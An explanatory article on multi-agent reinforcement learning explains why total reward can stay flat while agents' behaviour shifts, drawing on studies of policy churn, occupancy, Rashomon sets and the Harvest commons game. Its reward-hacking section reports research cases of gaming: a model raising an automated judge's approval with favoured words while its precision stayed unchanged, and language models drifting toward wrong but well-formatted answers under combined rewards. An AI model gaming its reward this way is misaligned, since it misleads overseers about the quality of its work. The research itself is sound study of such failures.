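# When task scores stay flat while agents' behaviour changes: what aggregate reward hides in learned policies

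## What does it mean for behaviour to change while the score stays flat?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, receives a number, called a reward, that rates the result, and adjusts itself to make higher rewards more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several such programs, called agents, learn in the same environment, and researchers usually judge the group by its total or average reward. That score can stay flat through a long stretch of training while the agents change what they do. For example, one agent may stop working, or two may take over a job that four used to share.

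An *agent* is the learner and decision-maker, and its environment is everything outside it. At each time step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and one step later it receives a single number called the *reward*. Its *policy* is the learned rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. The rule usually gives probabilities, such as a 0.7 probability of turning left at a particular junction. An *episode* is one complete round of interaction, such as a game, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over that episode, sometimes with later rewards discounted. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes the reward signal as a means of communicating "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Agents can therefore behave differently and still earn the same return.

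Training changes a policy through many small updates, and a *checkpoint* is a copy of the policy or policies saved at one point along the way. A *run* is one complete training, and its *seed* is the random starting number that distinguishes it from other runs of the same code. *Aggregate reward*, or the score, is one number made by summing or averaging returns over agents, episodes or tasks. In a typical example, *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the joint return of its teams over 1,000 test episodes at 100 evenly spaced checkpoints. A *disaggregated metric* gives a separate figure for each agent, role, event type or situation in the same episodes.

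### Shared and individual rewards

Designers of a multi-agent system must choose between giving each agent an *individual reward* for what happens to that agent and giving every agent in the team the same *shared reward*, whoever did the work. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) describes this choice as a dilemma. Under a shared reward, all agents pursue the team's result, but the signal is noisy because summing everyone's contributions destroys the information about who contributed what. Individual rewards keep that information and often speed up learning, but each agent may pursue its own gain in ways that harm the team.

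Who gets credit for intermediate steps can decide whether agents cooperate at all. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) varied only this in a cooking task, keeping the reward terms and the team total fixed. The chefs learned to cooperate when they shared the credit. When only the chef who took a step got credit for it, the return fell to 0.4, and in one version of the test usable ingredient placements dropped from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. Only one chef could supply ingredients in that kitchen, and it stopped doing so without a share of the credit.

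### Four agents at two checkpoints

Suppose four agents deliver parcels in a warehouse, and each earns one point for every parcel it delivers.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Checkpoint B | 12 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 25 |

A selection rule that looks only at the total keeps B. Rules of this general sort are routine: for its main results, *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the best-performing checkpoints saved during training. The habit is sensible if the score covers everything that matters. In the warehouse it selects a team in which two agents have doubled their deliveries and two have all but stopped. The average return per agent rises from 6 to 6.25, and the lowest return falls from 6 to 0. (The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, would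 register the change at once.)

A different summary of the same eight numbers reverses the choice. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, report *Nash welfare* next to the total. It is a geometric mean, so it is largest for a given total when all returns are equal. With returns $R_1, \dots, R_N$, none of them negative, their formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{NW} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log(1+R_i)\Big) - 1 .$$

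Checkpoint A scores 6 on this measure. Checkpoint B scores about 3.3.

Experiments by Mohamed and colleagues include a real counterpart to A and B. In a game called Clean Up, five agents earn a point for each apple they eat, but apples stop growing unless somebody cleans the river, which earns no points. The most productive learner in the comparison, whose agents count their peers' rewards as partly their own, harvested 1,530 apples but left its poorest agent with none, and its Nash welfare was 70. A learner with a built-in aversion to inequality harvested about 12% less, but each agent took roughly a fifth of the apples and Nash welfare was 270. A 12% gap is too wide to call the two scores equal, so the more equal outcome gives up more total reward here than it did between A and B. Still, across all the Clean Up settings they tried in tuning, one kind of learner had the highest total and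 another had the highest Nash welfare.

In the same experiment, the two agents with the lowest returns in the 1,530-apple team did 96% of the cleaning. Individual returns show which agents received reward, but they may be a poor guide to which agents worked, so a return of zero doesn't establish that an agent was idle. Agent 4 at checkpoint B might be standing in a corner, or it might be clearing the aisles for agents 1 and 2.

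If the deliveries stay the same but every agent instead receives the team total, the returns are (24, 24, 24, 24) at checkpoint A and (25, 25, 25, 25) at checkpoint B. Splitting the score by agent no longer helps, because all four agents have the same return at each checkpoint. Finding out that agent 3 went from six deliveries to one requires a record of actions. Even a complete delivery log doesn't fully capture an agent's *contribution*, the part of the team's result that depends on its actions, because an agent that clears aisles contributes without delivering anything.

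*Avalon-M1* (2026) still uses rewards for the group as a whole, training one policy to hire copies of itself into different roles. In its software-engineering environments, the share of building roles fell by 25.8 percentage points during training, while lead roles rose by 11.5 points and verification roles by 13.5. These figures come from counting roles, so they measure a change in behaviour but not whether the score stayed flat.

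### Two separate measurements

A claim that behaviour changed at a constant score needs one measurement for the score and another for the behaviour. Write $O(A)$ and $O(B)$ for the aggregate rewards of two policies. They form an *equal-score pair* if

$$|O(A) - O(B)| \le \varepsilon ,$$

where the margin $\varepsilon$ is fixed before anyone looks at the results. Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, use the same inequality under the name "outcome-similar". The margin matters a good deal. With $\varepsilon = 1$ the warehouse checkpoints are an equal-score pair. Under the relative margins of 1%, 2% and 3% that Cardei and colleagues apply to their own data they are not, because 24 and 25 differ by about 4%. Real scores are also estimates from a limited number of episodes, so whether two of them count as equal is partly a matter for statistical tests of equality.

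*Behavioural divergence* is a measured difference in what the agents do, and $D$ will stand for whichever measure the investigator has chosen. One candidate works directly on the policies. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, compare the action probabilities of two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in a given state $s$:

$$W(\pi,\pi' \mid s) = \tfrac12 \sum_a |\pi(a \mid s) - \pi'(a \mid s)| .$$

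$W$ is the total variation distance, the amount of probability that has moved from some actions to others. If an agent used to turn left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, and those probabilities are now swapped, then $W = 0.4$. Averaging $W$ over states gives one number between 0 and 1, which depends on which states are included.

Another candidate measure counts events. It applies the same half-sum of absolute differences to each agent's share of the parcels. The shares are 25% each at checkpoint A, and 48%, 48%, 4% and 0% at checkpoint B, so $D = 0.46$, meaning that almost half of the deliveries have moved to different agents. The result is the same under individual and shared pay because the calculation does not use the rewards. Two batches of test episodes from one unchanged checkpoint would rarely give a $D$ of exactly zero, so $D$ must exceed this chance level to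 indicate a change in behaviour.

### Which two things are under comparison

"The behaviour differs" can refer to several comparisons, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

| Comparison | What differs | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| Across checkpoints | The moment of training, for one agent in one run | Agent 3 makes 6 deliveries at A and 1 at B |
| Across agents | The agent, within one checkpoint | At B, agent 1 makes 12 deliveries and agent 4 makes none |
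| Across runs | The whole training: another seed, or another learning method | A second team, trained from scratch, also delivers 25 parcels |

A difference between agents describes how they divide the work at one moment, and it may have been there from the beginning. Only the comparison across checkpoints measures change. Comparing across runs is more complicated because agent 1 in one run has no particular relation to agent 1 in another. If a second team delivers (0, 1, 12, 12), it divides the work exactly as checkpoint B does, but with different agents in the busy positions. Mohamed and colleagues therefore rank the agents within each seed by final return and then average by rank. Separate runs also make it possible to test agents in *self-play*, with the partners they trained with, and in *cross-play*, with partners from another run.

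Much of the published evidence on equal scores compares separately trained policies. Cardei and colleagues paired learning methods with one another in each configuration of a task-allocation environment. This gave 276 comparisons, each between averages over five seeds, and they describe most of their cross-method comparisons as observational. If two policies can earn the same score in the same task by behaving differently, then an unchanged score between checkpoints does not prove that behaviour stayed the same. These comparisons do not show whether a single run ever moves from one behaviour to the other. Runs with different methods and seeds start from different random weights and may follow different update rules, while neighbouring checkpoints share nearly all of their training history. The frequency of divergence between methods is therefore not a reliable estimate of its frequency within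 a run.

A policy can keep changing within a single training run while its score stays flat, though the evidence for this comes from agents acting alone. Schaul and colleagues studied agents learning Atari video games with algorithms that estimate a value for every action and prefer the highest. Late in training, when performance no longer changed, the preferred action still switched in about 5% of states at every update. They call this *policy churn*, and it does not show a lasting shift in behaviour. By their estimate, a typical agent switches its preferred action about a million times per state over a whole training run, and these games offer at most 18 actions, so most switches must return to an earlier preference. Only a direct comparison would show how much two distant checkpoints differ. It is also unclear whether churn is wasteful. Schaul and colleagues found that it helps agents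 explore, but *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) reports that reducing it improved learning performance in a range of environments.

### Reward hacking and hidden internal differences

Behaviour change under a flat score differs from *reward hacking*, in which the score rises while the intended goal is missed. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition, which requires a true reward function and an imperfect proxy that the system optimises. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) connects this to Goodhart's Law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) identifies hacking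 between two training steps by a rise in expected proxy reward, $\hat J$, together with a fall in expected performance on the real task, $J$.

An equal-score pair involves no such second reward. If the warehouse owner cares only about parcels, checkpoint B is one parcel better than A and the owner has lost nothing, even though $D$ is still 0.46. The two ideas overlap when the owner also wanted something that the total leaves out, such as a team that can carry on after agent 1 breaks down. The total was then an imperfect proxy, and choosing B may have sacrificed part of the real goal. This overlap is hard to prevent by designing a better proxy. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. They prove that, over all policies, including those that act at random, two rewards that are not equivalent meet this condition only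 if one of them is constant.

Wahi points out that an exploit can raise the proxy without changing task quality. In one production system, a revised prompt raised the rate at which an automated judge approved of the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the model had started using words the judge rated highly. Its precision in finding defects did not change. This is a case of behaviour changing under a flat score if the score is precision, but it looks like a large improvement if the score is the judge's approval rate.

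Policies can also act identically but differ internally. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained several neural networks on the same expert demonstrations, then used formal verification to find networks that visit the same states and take the same actions but rely on different input features. One might depend mainly on the fuel gauge and another on the agent's coordinates. $D$ is zero for these networks by construction, whereas it is large for the equal-score pairs of interest. Gross and colleagues distinguish their case from that of several optimal policies for one objective, which typically represent different strategies with different actions. But a $D$ of zero holds only for the environment in which it was measured. When the researchers altered the environment, combining the networks gave more robust results than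 relying on a single one, which could not happen if the networks had all kept choosing the same actions.

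## Why can behaviour change while the score does not?

A score is a single number, but a policy determines how often each agent reaches each situation and what it does there, so very different policies can have the same total score. Training to raise the score does little to prevent a shift from one of these policies to another, because it provides no signal against changes that don't affect the score.

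### One equation, many unknowns

Write $J$ for the expected return of a policy, the quantity that a measured score estimates. Suppose there are finitely many states $s$ and actions $a$, action $a$ in state $s$ earns a reward $r(s,a)$, and a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, where the discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The return is a sum over time steps. Collecting its terms by state and action instead gives

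$$J=\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,r(s,a),\qquad d(s,a)=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

Here $d(s,a)$ is the expected, discounted frequency with which the policy reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. Researchers call $d$ the policy's *occupancy*. A policy affects its return only through $d$. Müller and Montúfar (2021) explain in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* that the return is a linear function of these frequencies but depends on the policy's action probabilities in a more complicated way.

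An agent can act in a state only as often as it reaches that state, so the table of frequencies $d$ must satisfy one equation for each state. With 100 states and four actions, $d$ has 400 entries and must satisfy 100 equations, so it can vary in 300 independent directions. Fixing the score $J$ adds one more equation, which leaves 299 directions unless the score is the best or the worst attainable.

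If the agent observes the whole state, the possible occupancies form a polytope, a flat-sided shape in many dimensions whose corners correspond to policies that never randomise. The occupancies that earn the same return form a flat slice through this shape. Müller and Montúfar show that an agent with only a partial view faces further, polynomial constraints on $d$, but the return is still linear in $d$. In a team, $a$ is the list of everyone's actions, so the table grows quickly. Four agents with four actions each have 256 joint actions in every state.

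A small example needs none of this machinery. Two agents share a reward of one point for each of ten interchangeable tasks. Either agent can do any task, and there is no deadline and no discount. If agent 1 completes $x_1$ tasks and agent 2 completes $x_2$, then $J=x_1+x_2$. A 5–5 split scores 10, and so do a 9–1 split and a 10–0 split. Counting which agent does which task, there are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ ways to divide the work, 252 of them even splits, and all 1,024 have the same score. (The 10–0 split has a counterpart among language-model agents, some of which leave the work to a partner.)

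### When the score does pin behaviour down

Slight changes to the task break the tie. Suppose each task takes one time step and the agents work in parallel.

| Split | No deadline or discount | Discount of 0.9 per step | Deadline after five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 10 | 8.19 | 10 |
| 9–1 | 10 | 7.13 | 6 |
| 10–0 | 10 | 6.51 | 5 |

With a discount or a deadline, only the even split earns the maximum. The score now fixes how much each agent does, but the 252 even splits still tie, so it does not fix which tasks each agent takes. If every task needs both agents at once, neither can drop out without costing the team all ten points. (Kitchens in the cooking game Overcooked, a common test of teamwork, include some that require cooperation and some that make it optional.)

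In general, the best attainable score determines behaviour when exactly one occupancy achieves it, and even then only in states the agents visit. A state they never reach has $d(s,a)=0$ for every action and adds nothing to the sum, so the policy could do anything there without changing the score. Such states may become important later, for example if a partner breaks down and the remaining agent enters one.

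Behaviour can vary more among policies that score slightly below the best, and the polytope gives a bound on how much. We rescale $d$ so that its entries sum to 1, and assume that every corner except the best one scores at least $\Delta$ below it. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best score is a weighted mixture of corners in which the inferior ones have a combined weight of at most $\varepsilon/\Delta$, so at most that fraction of its occupancy can differ from the optimum. If the next-best corner scores 10% below the best and $\varepsilon$ is 1% of the best score, the fraction is a tenth. If the next-best corner scores only 1% below, the bound is 100% and no longer limits the difference.

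Tasks with good alternative policies seem to be common in robot simulation. *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for finding such alternatives. It first trains one policy to maximise the task's reward. It then trains further policies to differ from those already found, on condition that each earns at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the first one's reward, for example 0.9. Lowering $\alpha$ generally admits a larger set of policies. With rewards for standing or walking, the method produced qualitatively different ways of moving.

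### The Rashomon effect

Leo Breiman introduced the term *Rashomon effect* to statistical modelling in 2001 to describe many models performing equally well. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) gives a general definition. Two models belong to the same Rashomon set if they differ by no more than a stated threshold on every chosen performance measure. They exhibit *multiplicity* if they also differ by more than a threshold on some other measure. Two agents with equal scores but different behaviour fit this definition if aggregate reward is the only performance measure and behavioural divergence is the other measure.

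Behaviour can vary more at the same score in sequential decisions than in classification. Two classifiers that are each 95% accurate can disagree on at most 10% of the test cases, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they disagree, and two perfect classifiers agree on every case. Policies have no such limit, since a state can have several correct actions. In the ten-task example, a team in which agent 1 does everything and a team in which agent 2 does everything both have perfect scores, yet they assign every task to a different agent.

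The term "Rashomon set" also has more than one meaning in work on reinforcement learning, so readers have to check which definition a paper uses. Gross and colleagues reserve it for policies that act identically and differ only internally. The 5–5 and 10–0 teams would not form a Rashomon set under their definition, though they exhibit multiplicity in the sense of Ganesh and colleagues.

Ordinary training produces such alternatives without anyone searching for them. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 18 simulated control tasks with ten seeds each. Returns were high, but the policies differed greatly between runs. In a task that rewards a simulated cheetah for running, one policy started with a small hop, another walked first, and a third made a medium hop and then a larger jump.

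They then changed the training method to make behaviour more similar across runs. Each run learns two estimates of how good an action is. Where the estimates differ, the new method makes the agent act more randomly, which keeps all runs close to the same uniform starting point until the estimates settle. Divergence between runs fell about a hundredfold at a comparable return. More random policies overlap more, which could explain part of this fall, but the actions that the policies took were also closer together. Runs with high return could evidently behave either similarly or differently, so the return had not determined which happened. Making the runs behave almost identically lowered the return by about 5% with one base algorithm and more than 10% with the other.

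### What else a total averages away

The ten-task example adds over agents, and a score usually adds over several other things too.

A total hides how results are spread over *time*. A team that makes 4, 0, 4 and 0 deliveries in successive hours has the same total as a team that makes 2 every hour. Scoring only the final hour would separate them. *Metric Aggregation Divergence* (Zhang, Nie and Zhao, 2026) studied this in policy search with simulated populations, a neighbouring field that does not use reinforcement learning. The ranking of policies often reversed when one stage of the analysis scored a simulation by its final step and the next stage scored it by its average. Replacing the average with the median made no significant difference. Reversals were also uncommon in a model of wolves and sheep, where populations rose or fell almost steadily, so this problem mainly affects behaviour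 that fluctuates.

A score also averages over episodes. A policy that makes ten deliveries in every warehouse layout has the same mean score as one that makes twenty in half the layouts and none in the rest.

*Reward components* matter most when designers combine several goals in one number. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, examined language models trained on mathematics problems with three rewards: one for a correct answer, one for the required format and one for keeping to a length limit. With equal weights, the profiles [1,0,0], [0,1,0] and [0,0,1] all give a reward of 1, so a correct but badly formatted answer earns the same reward as a wrong answer in the right format. Yuan and colleagues call this *profile aliasing*.

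Aliasing can affect training as well as hide its results. The experiments use GRPO, which samples eight answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose seven answers are wrong but tidy and short, with profile [0,1,1], and one is correct but untidy and long, with profile [1,0,0]. The seven score 2, the correct one scores 1, and the average is 1.875, so the update makes the only correct answer less likely. If all eight answers have the profile [0,1,1], their scores are equal and the group provides no signal about correctness.

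In one diagnostic run, the combined reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of a possible 3 between training steps 35 and 40, while its accuracy component fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length components together must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, close to their maximum of 2. Wrong answers that met the format and length conditions soon dominated the samples, and the answers became much shorter.

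The combined score rose here, so it was not a flat score that concealed the change. A comparison of finished models comes closer to an equal-score pair. Yuan and colleagues also devised a method that shifts weight during training towards rewards that are lagging, unstable or stagnant. On one model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, fixed weights led to an overall mean of 70.5 across the three criteria and shifting weights to 71.0, a gap of less than 1%. Average accuracy was 15.9% and 18.6% respectively. On another, Qwen3-4B, the overall mean pointed the wrong way for anyone who wanted correct answers:

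| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy (%) | Mean of accuracy, format and length |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.9 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 75.4 |
| Shifting weights | 60.7 | 66.8 |

Fixed weights nearly doubled the accuracy of DeepSeek-Math-7B from its starting level of 8.5%, so they did not harm every model. Calling the result "hacking" assumes that accuracy was the real goal. Someone who valued format and length as much as correctness would prefer the model trained with fixed weights. Few people would, which suggests that the equal weights poorly reflected what the designers wanted.

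### Can training get from one policy to another?

The existence of two equal-score policies doesn't show that training can move between them, because a region of lower scores might lie in the way. For a single agent there is always a route around it. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2023), in *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the policies scoring at least a given level form one connected set. Their proof constructs the path. If $\mu_1(s)$ and $\mu_2(s)$ are the long-run shares of time that policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ spend in state $s$, the intermediate policies are

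$$\pi_\alpha(a\mid s)=\frac{\alpha\,\mu_1(s)\,\pi_1(a\mid s)+(1-\alpha)\,\mu_2(s)\,\pi_2(a\mid s)}{\alpha\,\mu_1(s)+(1-\alpha)\,\mu_2(s)},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1 .$$

In each state, the formula gives more weight to the policy that visits that state more often. This makes the occupancy of $\pi_\alpha$ a weighted average of the two original occupancies. Because return is linear in occupancy, the return of $\pi_\alpha$ is the same weighted average of the two original returns. If both policies score 24, every policy along the path scores 24. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the agent keeps returning to every state whatever its policy. Zeng and colleagues extend it to a class of large neural networks.

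Teams whose members choose independently are different. Suppose a team earns a point if exactly one of two agents does a task. If agent 1 does it with probability $p$ and agent 2 with probability $q$, the expected score is $p+q-2pq$. Handing the task from agent 1 to agent 2 means going from $(p,q)=(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, both of which score 1. Any continuous path between them passes through a point where $p=q$, and the score there is at most one half. If the team instead earns its point whenever at least one agent does the task, the score can stay at 1 throughout, because agent 2 can start before agent 1 stops. Whether a team can swap roles under a perfectly flat score may therefore depend on whether duplicated effort lowers the score.

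When a policy can change gradually without changing the reward, the reward does not prevent it from drifting. A learning algorithm estimates which small change would raise the return and makes that change, but the estimates are noisy because they come from a limited sample of experience. If this noise leaves one of the ten tasks undone, the score falls by a point and later updates tend to correct the error. Transferring a task from one agent to the other leaves the score unchanged, so no correction follows, and many such transfers could turn a 5–5 split into a 9–1 split. Other parts of the training objective, such as a bonus for randomness, may still favour some equal-reward policies over others.

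### Policy churn and its causes

The policy churn that Schaul and colleagues found in 2022 on flat stretches of training also occurs at every other stage. In typical runs of DQN, a standard algorithm for Atari games, they compared the network with a copy one update older on states from the agent's stored experience. The preferred, or *greedy*, action differed in about 10% of states. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a 10% change would take, the median answer was 1,000.

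The researchers propose that two conditions together cause churn. A neural network uses the same parameters for every state, so an update computed from a small batch of experience (32 transitions in one of their agents) changes its outputs for all of them. The updates are also noisy, so if the network values two actions at 5.01 and 5.00, a stray change of 0.02 can reverse their order. Experiments support this explanation. Churn stayed high when the researchers froze the distribution of training data, and again when they trained the network on observed returns instead of its own shifting estimates. It dropped sharply when they replaced deep learning with a linear function of fixed features. An algorithm that widens the gap between the best action's value and the values of the others also reduced it.

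The 2024 follow-up, *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, defines churn more narrowly, as the change in a network's output on states outside the batch it has just trained on, which separates side effects from intended learning. The *chain effect* is a loop in which an update causes churn in the estimated values and in the policy, each distorts the other, and the distortions bias the next update. The study found churn in several algorithms besides DQN, including PPO. PPO limits how far action probabilities can move in one round of training, but it applies that limit only to states in the current batch, so churn can push probabilities past the limit in other states.

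Penalising changes on a separate batch often raised returns. For PPO with networks four times the usual width, the average return on a simulated four-legged walker task rose from about 3,000 to 4,900. In one of six maze tasks, however, penalising policy churn lowered the average score from 30 to 27. Gains as large as the walker's show that churn during learning is not always harmless, but they don't measure how much of the churn on a plateau matters.

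### Which changes are harmless?

Schaul and colleagues call the set of policies that have the same value as a given policy in every state its *null space*. Some of these policies differ only trivially. For example, the controls may have no effect while a character is falling, so every button gives the same result. Similarly, going up and then left reaches the same square as going left and then up. Large null spaces would explain how an agent can play Pong almost perfectly while its greedy action keeps changing in a noticeable share of states.

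Most of the swaps they found were not between equivalent actions, which seems to contradict this. But the test counted actions as equivalent only if their buttons were known to have identical effects. Two buttons that generally have different effects can still be interchangeable in mid-fall, or lead to the same result two moves later. Most of the churn could therefore be harmless, but the evidence doesn't establish how much of it is.

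"Harmless" here means harmless to the return. Exchanging two buttons in mid-fall affects neither the score nor anything else. The 5–5 and 10–0 teams also have equal value at the start, but the difference between them matters because handing over a task changes who does the work.

Counting changed actions is therefore a weak test of whether behaviour has changed, because it can overstate or understate the difference. If an agent reverses its choice in 10% of states, but only during free fall, nothing visible happens. If it reverses its choice in just one state out of a hundred, and that state is the doorway where it picks the left or right half of the warehouse, it may spend the rest of the episode in the other half. The average change in action probabilities is then only 0.01, while the occupancy $d$ is almost entirely different. Detecting a meaningful change requires comparing what agents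 do over whole episodes, at checkpoints far enough apart for a lasting difference to show.

### Teams that keep changing after the return levels off

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, July 2026) looked for such differences between checkpoints in teams of agents. The researchers trained the agents with a multi-agent version of PPO in two environments. In the first, two robots in a small simulated warehouse earn a point for each requested shelf they deliver. In the second, two defenders try to stay near a target location and keep an adversary away from it. At successive checkpoints, the researchers recorded what each agent observed and did, then used a program to search for short logical rules that reproduced the agent's choices. In one rule, a robot turns right if it is carrying a requested shelf and the delivery point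 is to the east.

To compare two agents, they gave both sets of rules the same situations. If the rules recommend the sets of actions $A_1$ and $A_2$ in a situation, the *semantic distance* there is

$$\delta = 1-\frac{|A_1\cap A_2|}{|A_1\cup A_2|} .$$

If one agent's rules recommend only "forward" and the other's recommend "forward" or "left", the distance is 0.5. The average distance over situations measures how differently the agents behave, as far as their rules capture that behaviour.

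The warehouse robots became more alike as training went on, for every action except turning right. The two defenders remained nearly as different from each other as from the adversary, although they had the same goal. Veronese and colleagues suggest that the defenders had taken complementary roles, each covering a different location. In both environments, the distances between agents kept changing after the return had converged, which the researchers interpret as the policies still being refined while the return stayed stable.

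This study is closer to warehouse teams A and B than anything measured on Atari, because it follows several agents through one training process. The link between the rules and the policies is weak, though. A warehouse robot's rules recommended the action it took at most about 30% of the time, up from about 8% early in training. The distance between two rule sets could change because the rule-finding program fitted one agent better, even if neither agent behaved differently. In the warehouse, the match between rules and behaviour also settled before the return did. The averages cover ten seeds in the warehouse and five in the other environment. "Converged" describes the shape of a curve, and the study sets no margin $\varepsilon$ within which scores count as equal. Counting each agent's deliveries and movements at the same checkpoints would test the interpretation without relying on the rules.

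## What does a group total hide when each agent has its own reward?

When each agent earns its own reward, adding the returns together discards the record of who received what. The total can also hide changes in how the agents behave. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained a group of agents that shared a field of apples. Late in training, the group collected slightly more apples than it had near the start, but its members were now regularly knocking one another out of the game.

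### The commons game

The agents move around a grid and earn reward by collecting apples. An apple can grow back only if other apples remain nearby. If $L$ apples lie within two squares of an empty site, the probability that the site refills at the next time step is

$$p(L)=\begin{cases}0 & L=0\\ 0.01 & L=1\text{ or }2\\ 0.05 & L=3\text{ or }4\\ 0.1 & L>4\end{cases}$$

An empty site refills after about ten steps on average if it has five or more neighbouring apples, and after about a hundred if it has one or two. If the agents strip a patch bare, it stays bare until the episode ends, after 1,000 steps. An agent that takes the last apples in a patch keeps their full value, while the whole group bears the loss of regrowth. Economists call this a *common-pool resource* problem, and it also arises in fisheries and on grazing land. Later papers call the game Harvest.

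Agents can also fire a time-out beam, which removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. A hit doesn't directly reward or penalize either agent, but the target can't collect apples while it is out, and the shooter loses the time it spent chasing and aiming.

Each agent learned independently from only its own observations and rewards, using DQN, the algorithm Schaul and colleagues studied on Atari. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest efficiently without exhausting the apples, so DQN can learn restraint when no other agent can take the apples it leaves.

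### Four measures of a group

Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number can track a group whose members have partly conflicting interests, so they define four measures. Let $R_i$ be the return of agent $i$, $N$ the number of agents and $T$ the number of time steps in the episode.

$$U=\frac{1}{T}\sum_i R_i \qquad\qquad E=1-\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |R_i-R_j|}{2N\sum_i R_i}$$

$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i t_i \qquad\qquad P=\frac{1}{T}\Big(NT-\sum_i\sum_t I_{i,t}\Big)$$

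*Efficiency*, $U$, is the group's total reward per time step and serves as the score. *Equality*, $E$, is one minus the Gini coefficient, so it equals 1 when all returns are the same. *Sustainability*, $S$, is based on $t_i$, the average time step at which agent $i$ collects its apples, so it is low when the group strips the field early. *Peace*, $P$, is the average number of agents in play, calculated from an indicator $I_{i,t}$ that is 1 if agent $i$ is in time-out at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. A hit removes an agent from play for up to 25 steps, so forty hits in an episode lower $P$ by about one, as if one agent had sat out the whole episode.

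### Three phases of training

Perolat and colleagues call the period up to about episode 900 *naivety*. The agents start by moving at random and picking up any apples they reach. They harvest so poorly that the field stays full of apples, which keeps efficiency close to its peak. They find no benefit in tagging and soon stop, so peace rises.

In the next phase, *tragedy*, each agent has become better at harvesting, and this lowers the group's total. The agents have learned to head for dense patches, and they strip them faster than the apples regrow. At the worst point, the field is empty about 500 steps into the episode, and the group collects less than half as many apples as it did when its members acted at random.

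*Maturity* begins at about episode 1,500. Agents learn that when apples are scarce, tagging a rival leaves more for themselves, and they keep tagging one another even when apples are more plentiful. Peace declines steadily, while efficiency and sustainability recover to slightly above their original levels. Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to fewer agents harvesting at any moment, which gives apples time to regrow.

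A control experiment supports this explanation. Without the beam, agents frequently exhausted the field before the episode ended, and sustainability ended much lower. However, removing the beam also prevents agents from defending a territory, so the control does not isolate the effect of thinning. Territory clearly mattered in another experiment, where only one of twelve agents could tag. That agent kept to a small area, drove the others out and harvested it sustainably, while the other eleven depleted most of the map and earned less.

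### An early and a late checkpoint

Efficiency falls to less than half its early level and then climbs past it, so it must match the early level at some point on the climb. A checkpoint from that point and one from the middle of the naivety phase would have nearly equal scores.

| | Naivety | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Close to its maximum | Recovers, then slightly passes the early level |
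| Sustainability | Starts high and declines | Recovers, then slightly passes the original level |
| Peace | Rises as agents stop tagging | Falls as tagging spreads |
| Why apples last | Agents harvest badly | Agents keep one another out of play |

Peace reliably separates the two checkpoints, but sustainability does not, because it recovers along with efficiency. The score was not flat in between, so the whole curve would show that something had happened, but a comparison of the two checkpoints' totals alone would not.

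Peace is also a group average, so it can hide which agents get hit. In a group of twelve, $P$ is 11 whether each agent spends a twelfth of the episode in time-out or one agent spends the whole episode there. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) addresses this by reporting return, peace and beam use for each type of agent in a version of Harvest with unequal agents. Its most successful learners closed the gap in peace between the types and also raised returns.

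The recovery does not always occur in Harvest. Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, trained ten independent DQN agents in a recreated version of the game that also had a time-out beam, and the damage was visible in the group total. Averaged over ten runs, the return per agent peaked near 67 early in training and then fell to about 50, while the average time of collection became earlier, moving from about step 480 to step 260.

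Scores were closer to equal in Wu and Silva's other experiments, where agents formed opinions of one another's conduct and earned extra reward in training for a good reputation. When agents kept these opinions private, the number of apples collected varied little from run to run, but the time of collection varied a lot. In some runs the agents evidently harvested early, while in others they collected a similar number of apples over the whole episode.

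### The agent that never learned to eat

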